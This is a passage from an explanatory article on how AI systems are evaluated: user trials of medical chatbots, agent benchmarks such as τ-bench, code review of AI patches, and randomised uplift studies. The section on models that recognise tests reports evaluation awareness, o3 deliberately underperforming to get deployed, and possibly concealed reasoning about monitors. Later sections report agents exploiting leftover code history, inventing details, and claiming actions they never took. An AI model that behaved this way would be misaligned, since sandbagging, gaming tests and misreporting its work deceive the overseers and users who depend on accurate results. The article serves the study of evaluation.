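The average fell from 94.9% for the models alone to about 69% in conversation, partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and only 7 of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

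The models made mistakes too. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the participant who got the correct advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about.

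The rest of the loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. In at least half of the conversations that contained a relevant condition, the participant's final answer did not include one.

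The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Fewer than 34.5% of chatbot users named one, which implies that at most about 48% of the control group did. The control group was also better at naming the most serious conditions.

The chatbots made no detectable difference to how often participants chose the correct course of action. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, but participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on comparisons between groups is nearly 6 percentage points, so a small benefit or harm remains possible. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

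### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without real users would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's exam score with the participants' success, scenario by scenario. The models usually reached 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the scenario right.

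Some of this mismatch may be noise. The tinnitus score, for instance, was based on only six questions, so a single answer could move it by 17 percentage points. Noise of this size would hide a moderate correlation, but it would not explain why the exam score was higher than the participants' score in 56 of 60 comparisons.

For the simulated version, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations. Its instructions were to use everyday language, invent no symptoms and answer the same two questions as the human participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, which was far better than the real people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong.

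The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. If its predictions had been perfect, real people would have done 10 points better on a scenario where the simulated patients did 10 points better. For choosing a course of action, the actual difference was 3.3 points with GPT-4o, 3.1 with Llama 3 and 2.0 with Command R+, all with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and real results.

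A likely reason is that the model simulating the patient was itself good at diagnosis. GPT-4o alone named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, so it could probably identify which symptoms to mention and which suggestion to accept. Telling the model to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove what it learned in training. Simulated users can still reveal obvious faults, as they did at Nubank, but anyone using them to predict human behaviour first has to compare them with humans.

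### Older models, acted symptoms and strict scoring

Developers have since replaced all three models, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models alone already did that in about 95% of cases. Accuracy was lost in the conversations between users and models. To reduce that loss, a chatbot would have to ask for missing symptoms and make its best suggestion stand out. Newer models may well do both, but higher exam scores aren't evidence that they do. Finding out whether users now get better results would require repeating the trial with newer models.

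The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out an illness they didn't have. Real patients can answer a follow-up question about where it hurts and have a strong reason to get the decision right, but they may also be frightened or confused. All four groups acted out the same scenarios, so acting alone doesn't explain why the control group named more relevant conditions. But acting may have hindered the chatbot users more, because they had to describe an imaginary illness at length, while people in the control group could type a few words into a search engine.

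Software scored the conditions people named, accepting an answer if its spelling differed by no more than 20% from an entry on the doctors' list. A correct description in other words could fail, but when the researchers marked 200 answers by hand, they found that the software had wrongly accepted only two and wrongly rejected only two. A more important limitation is that someone with a brain haemorrhage needs to call an ambulance, whether or not they can name the condition. The chatbots neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt that decision.

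The trial's control group had the NHS website, which offers free, reliable advice written for the public. The same chatbots might have helped people who had nothing comparable. Nobody in the trial was ill, so it measured decisions that usually affect health rather than health itself.

### Models that recognise tests

In the medical trial, test scores failed to predict results mostly because of how the model and its users interacted. Scores can also mislead when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*, and they usually look for it in the reasoning that many models write out before answering.

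The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recalled that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned a possible test in only perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, and that OpenAI's o3 later showed much stronger signs of evaluation awareness. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models have since gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

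Evaluation awareness can develop without any training on safety tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3 during the stage of training meant to improve its abilities. They gave it alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Its reasoning mentioned such a test in 2% of cases at first and 20.6% later, although this stage did not train o3 on any alignment tests. They also searched for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model's behaviour. This broader pattern appeared in only about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

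A model can notice that it is being tested without acting differently. To detect changes in behaviour, Anthropic examines the model's internal activity and counts a conversation only if awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the figure by this stricter standard was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how much the choices changed, or whether they became better or worse.

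Models can do better or worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent working on a long task comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. A model that wrongly guesses the purpose of a test may therefore look less safe than it is.

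A test can also make a model look better, as a small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 showed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the added sentence only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. The sentence revealed both that the task was a test and what the test was about, so the result is compatible with that of Hsu and Arnesen. It comes from a single task and a few days' work, and the post describes it as very tentative.

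Tests of ability face a related problem called *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, o3 learned that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. The model deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of runs late in the training for abilities, and the released version did so in 10.8%. A developer that relies on such a test might underestimate what its model can do, which could affect release decisions.

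A fall in remarks about tests does not prove that a model notices fewer of them. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests or just write about them less. In another of the o3 tests, which gave the model a chance to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by the time of release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

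METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded from its work on GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. The UK AI Security Institute found in its pre-release tests that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

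Building tests from real use can make them harder for models to recognise. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method cuts off an old ChatGPT conversation before one of the replies and has a new model write that reply instead. OpenAI applied it to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify users. The method correctly predicted whether errors would become more or less common in 92% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

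Outside evaluators generally can't do the same because real conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Even with more data, the method couldn't measure how users respond to the new reply, because their side of the conversation is a recording. If a chatbot gave good medical advice that a patient would ignore, Deployment Simulation would measure the quality of the advice but miss that the patient didn't follow it.

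## Tests of AI agents that check what was done

Testers can check what an AI agent did instead of relying on what it wrote. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about flights, an agent with access to an airline's booking system changes records that a tester can inspect. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes evaluating a flight booking by checking the database rather than the agent's message.

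Tests can also check what an agent did in a web browser or on a whole computer. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, checks an online shop's records for an order, since a confirmation page alone doesn't prove that the order went through. OSWorld, which gives agents control of an operating system, checks files, settings and databases after the agent finishes.

The business-software company Salesforce built a test of this kind for customer-service agents. It calls the approach "outcome-based evaluation", although the test checks only the end state. The company compares the method to looking for a refund in a billing system instead of rereading the chat.

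### One test, step by step

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (2024) describes a task in which a customer returns something to an online shop:

1. A program loads a database of products, customers and orders. The agent can't see it directly. It has a set of tools for looking up records and changing them, and a written policy that it must follow.
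2. A second language model plays the customer. Its instructions, which the agent can't see, describe what the customer wants.
3. The two exchange messages, and the agent calls tools as it needs them. It can look up as many records as it likes.
4. At the end, the program compares the database with the correct one. The agent succeeds only if it has made a single change, the return of one particular item with the refund going to one particular credit card. Its messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64, which answer the customer's questions.

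The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers the design well suited to measuring consistency, because comparing two databases doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. However, the simulated customer can behave differently from one run to the next, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that such customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

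The current successor is Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, which corrected some of the older tasks and added banking and voice. The banking agent has to search 698 documents on the bank's products and internal procedures. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a task requires an average of 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. The policies on the two requests interact, so an agent that handles them in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong state.

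OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best score at launch, completing 25.5% of the banking tasks on the first try, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, so part of the increase may come from a different set-up. On the older retail and airline tasks, leading models routinely score above 80%.

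Scores also depend on whether the customer types or speaks. In *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks by text, while voice agents completed only 31–51% of the same tasks, even with clear audio. Sierra's *τ-Voice* update reports that voice agents now reach about 79% of text performance, up from roughly 45% in the original tests.

### Reliability over repeated trials

An agent that completes a task once may fail at the next attempt, so testers often run each task several times. If p is the chance of success in one trial, two measures describe what happens over k independent trials:

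pass@k = chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = chance that every trial succeeds = p^k

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of four independent trials, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough. For example, a programmer could ask for four versions of a function and keep the one that works, if she can tell which one does. A bank's customers get only one attempt each, so pass^k is more relevant to them.

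These formulas apply to a single task. Across a whole benchmark, agents with the same average success rate can perform very differently. One might have an 80% chance of success on each task, while another might always succeed on four-fifths of the tasks and always fail on the rest. For the second agent, both measures would be 80% for any number of trials.

Real agents fall in between. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran each τ-bench task four times, and GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of retail trials. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have passed 99.8% of tasks at least once (pass@4) and 39% all four times (pass^4). The actual figures were 92% and 58%, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A shop that can recognise those tasks in advance can send them to its staff.

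### Right end state, wrong procedure

An agent can leave the database exactly as it should be and still mislead the customer or break the company's rules. Cao and colleagues looked for such cases among the successes of three models, all since replaced. They had GPT-5 read each transcript and check six things: whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered her questions. A trial counted as a clean success only if it passed all six checks. The retail results were:

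| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success by τ-bench's own scoring | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Clean success | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Success in all four trials | 58% | 31% | 46% |
| Clean success in all four trials | 24% | 4% | 3% |

Across retail and airline tasks, between 27% and 78% of each model's successes involved a violation. Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the benchmark, but lower when only successes without violations counted. Mistral-Large-3 often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. GPT-5 sometimes promised to do something and then never called the tool to do it.

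GPT-5 judged its own transcripts as well as the others, which could have biased the results in its favour. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it flagged and agreed with about 94% of its verdicts, but reviewing flagged cases doesn't measure how many violations it missed. The six checks also treat every violation as equally serious.

How alarming such figures are depends heavily on the severity of the violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on τ²-bench, the second version of the test. But by far the most common violation in the wider set of transcripts was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions prohibited. In another violation, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 but did not use the calculator tool. Either would matter far less to a customer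 than an invented refund.

A checker can also pass an agent that does no work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calculated that an agent that does nothing would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In many airline tasks the right response is to refuse, for example when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay unchanged. The idle agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^4 is also 38%. In the airline trials run by Cao and colleagues, Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 28% and Mistral-Large-3 scored 18%, although the two studies may have used different versions of the tasks.

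Agents can find shortcuts. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left over from earlier trials. Checkers can also reject correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, partly because the checker rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. The model scored 95% after a researcher corrected such faults and gave it a less restrictive set-up.

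A checker misses side effects it doesn't test for. Sierra found that many models do what the customer asked but also do something she didn't ask for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. A checker that looked only for the new card would pass them. τ-bench checks the whole database, so it catches the extra dispute, but it misses wrong advice about the bank's rules because that advice doesn't change the database.

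### Code that passes its tests

Programming benchmarks have a similar weakness. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent real problem reports from open-source Python projects and asks it to fix the code. The agent passes if automated tests show that its change fixes the fault and breaks nothing else they cover. In a real project, a maintainer would also review the proposed change, known as a pull request, and decide whether to merge it into the main code.

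METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, but approved only 68% of them. To account for good code that fails a second review, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%.

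Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 30. Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or didn't solve the original problem.

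The agents were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the change after the maintainer's comments. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the faults. The maintainers also knew that nothing would be merged, and they couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR found weak signs that approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but these disappeared when it included only the best model at each date.

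The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Later models still fall short on some real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Those tasks differed from METR's, so we can't infer from this how far the gap in code review has closed.

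Automated tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. This was rare in METR's sample, which included 27 problems where an AI-written change had failed the tests. The maintainers would have accepted a failed change for only one of them.

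Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, designed the FrontierCode benchmark around whether maintainers would merge an agent's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 projects wrote down what would stop them from merging a change. The checks include limits on which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may alter, so unnecessary changes count against the agent.

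One task is to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. Users would see the same text either way, but if a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there. An ordinary test can't detect this fault because it doesn't affect the output until someone changes the code.

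Claude Opus 4.8 led FrontierCode at launch in June 2026, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists a score of 54.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 in October, on a revised version of the benchmark. Software and language models assign these scores using the maintainers' criteria, so the scores are predictions of what a maintainer would do.

### Whether to score the route

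Scoring an agent's steps as well as its end state can reveal bad conduct that a correct end state hides. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026), published in *PLOS Medicine*, argues for this approach. When a patient comes to an emergency department with abdominal pain, the doctor's questions guide the blood tests, which guide the scans and the treatment. An agent that reaches the right diagnosis after needless or badly ordered tests has not done as well as one that followed the guidelines efficiently.

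One proposal is to score a medical AI agent on three things that a score for its final diagnosis would miss: whether each action makes sense at that point, whether the agent avoids unsafe steps such as recommending a drug without checking for reasons not to give it, and whether it avoids unnecessary tests and costs.

Anthropic's guide advises against checking that an agent took particular steps in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't foresee, and a rigid checker marks these as failures. In one τ²-bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test because it found and used a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers its solution better for the user than the official one, though it might be worse for the airline.

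The two positions are similar in that both let an agent choose its own route within limits. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues suggest that panels of clinicians define a range of acceptable practice rather than a single correct route. Anthropic's own example of a refund test requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and limits the refund to $100. The main difficulty is deciding what the limits should be.

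A test can reasonably score whether an agent followed a rule if breaking that rule could hurt someone in a way that the end state doesn't show. An unnecessary scan costs money and may expose the patient to radiation, even if the diagnosis is right. Skipping an identity check does no harm in a simulation where every customer is genuine, but in a real bank it would eventually let a thief into somebody's account. The order in which an agent looks up two records usually harms nobody, so a test has no good reason to score it.

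Scoring an agent's steps takes more work because experts have to agree on the limits and update them as practice changes. It also gives agents a new way to exploit the test, since they could learn to perform every recommended safety check without using the results.

### From simulated to real results

GitHub's *Outcomes*, a specification for automated workflows on the code-hosting site, classifies each of an agent's actions by the later state of the real project that received it, not by the agent's own assessment. A pull request counts as accepted if someone merges it and as rejected if someone closes it without merging. A problem report counts as accepted if someone closes it as completed, and a label counts as accepted if it stays in place. Other results remain "pending" or "unknown".

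GitHub describes each evaluation as a snapshot, so a result's classification can change, and in combined reports a later rejection replaces an earlier acceptance. GitHub also divides the cost of the AI by the number of accepted results. If a workflow uses 200 credits and people accept eight of its changes, each accepted change costs 25 credits. A workflow that became cheaper only by doing less useful work would show no improvement on this measure.

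This is a real advance on a simulation, because the people who accept or reject the work have to deal with the consequences. But acceptance is only a rough guide to value. GitHub counts a corrected spelling mistake the same as a repaired security flaw, without estimating what either is worth. A comment counts as accepted if somebody replies to it, even if the reply is a complaint. Acceptance also depends partly on how agents and reviewers work together. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' pull requests succeeded when the agents responded to reviewers' comments and brought the work closer to what the reviewers wanted.

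GitHub's records also don't include what would have happened without the agent. If a maintainer merges an agent's fix on Monday, a volunteer might otherwise have made the same fix on Tuesday. The agent's effect would then be one less day of the bug for users, plus the volunteer's time saved, minus the time the maintainer spent reviewing the fix.

A simulated end state is even further from an outcome. When an agent in τ-bench books the right flight, no real person takes it. A language model plays the passenger, and the reservation disappears when the program resets the database for the next trial.

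## Randomised experiments with individual users

The most direct way to measure how an AI system affects its users is to randomly assign some people to work with it and others to work without it or with an older tool. AI developers and governments often call these experiments *human uplift studies*. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the name is misleading, because access to AI does not always improve performance.

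Experimenters can randomise either people or tasks. In the British trial of medical chatbots, Bean and colleagues assigned each participant to one group at random. In other experiments, each participant does some tasks with AI and some without, with the tasks assigned at random. Differences in skill between participants then matter much less, so a few dozen people can be enough. But habits carry over between tasks, and a programmer who has used AI all week may work differently on the one task she has to do without it.

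### Threats to a fair comparison

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts standards from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering to trials of AI. Its 33 guidelines fall under five principles: construct validity, external validity, internal validity (whether the AI caused the difference between the groups), statistics strong enough to support the claim, and work that outsiders can check and repeat. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines are better.

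A *p-value* is the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the AI had no effect. In many fields, a result counts as significant if p is below 0.05, but the guidelines set the threshold at 0.005 for new claims about AI. In the algebra example, 60% of pupils passed with the chatbot and 50% without it, which gives a p-value of about 0.04, low enough for the usual threshold but not for the stricter one.

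A lower significance threshold makes false alarms rarer but requires bigger trials. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers need about 70% more participants at a threshold of 0.005 than at 0.05. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people who ran them, and half of those studies had 110 participants or fewer. Missing a real effect could also be worse than a false alarm if the effect is dangerous, such as help with building a weapon.

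Several threats to a trial's validity are much more serious with AI than with a drug. One is that members of the control group may secretly use AI, which they can usually open in a browser. Suppose a fifth of the algebra control group did so and benefited as much as the chatbot group. The control group's pass rate would be 52% instead of 50%, and the measured effect would shrink from 10 percentage points to 8. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, block websites, or offer an amnesty after the study to anyone who admits to using AI.

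Excluding pupils who cheated can create a new bias, because they may be the ones who were struggling. The guidelines therefore make *intention-to-treat* the main analysis. It compares everyone assigned to use AI with everyone assigned to work without it, whether or not they followed that assignment. This keeps the groups comparable, but it measures the effect of being offered the AI, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it.

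Another threat is that the AI may change during the trial. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests although its name had not changed, and the earlier version was no longer available. If such an update reaches all participants at the same time, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If it reaches only some, the participants using the AI no longer all receive the same treatment. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version until the study ends.

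Participants also know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for a conversation with a chatbot. Some of those given AI may try harder because they expect it to help. Those without it may give up, or work harder to prove they don't need it. Researchers can at least avoid telling graders which group each participant was in.

Finally, users improve with practice. An interviewee at an AI company expected complete novices to gain little at first but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Researchers can train participants beforehand, or measure their experience and balance it between the groups. But a trial of today's users may underestimate what people will be able to do with the same model next year.

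### METR's experiments with programmers

METR ran into several of these problems in its experiments on software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

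The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80.

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.03 or 0.04. Under the 2026 guidelines, that result would be suggestive but not yet strong. The participants also knew their projects unusually well, so they had less to gain from a tool that could explain the code to them.

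METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first experiment.

| | First experiment | Second experiment, returning developers | Second experiment, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
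| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates point to a speed-up, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable for the more basic reason that the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

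Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 alone. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't change it for the other six. Using AI cuts her total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If she keeps those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

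Randomisation can't correct this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. It considers its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

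The measurements also had problems. Developers who started an agent and worked on something else while it ran found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some developers wrote different amounts of tests and documentation with AI than without it, so the finished work was not always the same.

METR considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the comparison would need more developers. Another option is to give everyone the same task. METR tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants had eight active working hours to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level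 that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Every participant had an AI model, so nobody had to be persuaded to work without one. But the 1.8 figure is the advantage of one model over another on one task, so it can't be compared with the 19% slowdown, which was measured against working without AI.

Without a randomised control group, estimates of the total effect are much less certain. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff in January 2026 and estimate how long the same work would have taken an experienced engineer. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit, partly because people use AI for the tasks it suits best and for extras they would otherwise have skipped. The person with the highest figure typically ran more than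 two agents at once. An experiment that assigns one task at a time, as METR's randomised experiment did, would not capture the effect of working this way.

Time saved on a task can also overstate the value gained. A researcher might use AI to build an attractive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but without AI she would not have built it at all. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These figures may also be too high, since the developers in the first experiment overestimated their own speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that mistake, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

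### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners do practical laboratory work. Developers and governments worry about this because models score well on written biology tests, but those scores don't show whether a beginner can do the work by hand. The eight-week trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience.

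The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. The researchers supplied the laptops and blocked AI for the control group, and the people who judged success did not know who had used AI. Four members of the control group later admitted to some use of AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

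The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed a core set of tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant (p = 0.76).

With only nine successes in total, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than halved the rate or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was still wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, and they chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

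Unlike the programmers, the participants with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

One of the trial's researchers reports that the main result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions (METR, 2026). He also says such evidence is hard to keep up to date, since the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. He suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests still predict what people can do. He warns that participants may not have got the most out of the models. For example, about 40% never uploaded a photograph, which the models could have used to help work out what had gone wrong.

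The trial therefore measured what beginners could do in the summer of 2025 with those models and a few hours of training. It did not measure what experts could do with the same models, or what beginners could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Doctors who don't use the advice

A trial can also show how much people rely on AI when they have it. In *First, do NOHARM* (2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues asked 101 American doctors to write treatment plans for cases that general doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The order of the conditions varied between doctors so that practice or tiredness would not favour one condition.

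Specialists had already rated the possible actions in each case, from clearly beneficial to severely harmful. The researchers scored each plan by which actions it included and which it left out, giving more weight to mistakes that could do more harm. On average, plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one without it.

Some doctors who could use AI never opened it. The gap was larger when the researchers compared plans by whether the doctor had actually used the AI, but use was not randomised. Only the smaller gap, between the assigned conditions, comes from a randomised comparison.

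Doctors with AI scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, much as members of the public did with the medical chatbots. On average they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding the missing recommendations would have raised the doctors' scores above the AI's, because the doctors also thought of good actions that the AI missed. The calculation assumes that doctors can recognise which recommendations are good. The trial evaluated written plans, and no patient received treatment based on them.

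### Performance after the AI is gone

Most trials measure how people perform while they have the AI. Somebody learning a skill also needs to perform without it, and so does a doctor when the software fails. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate these questions. Imagine that researchers could observe the same group of doctors on the same day in four different histories:

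| History | Correct diagnoses that day |
|---|---|
| Never had AI | 70% |
| Has AI for the first time today | 80% |
| Has had AI every day, including today | 76% |
| Had AI every day until yesterday, but not today | 65% |

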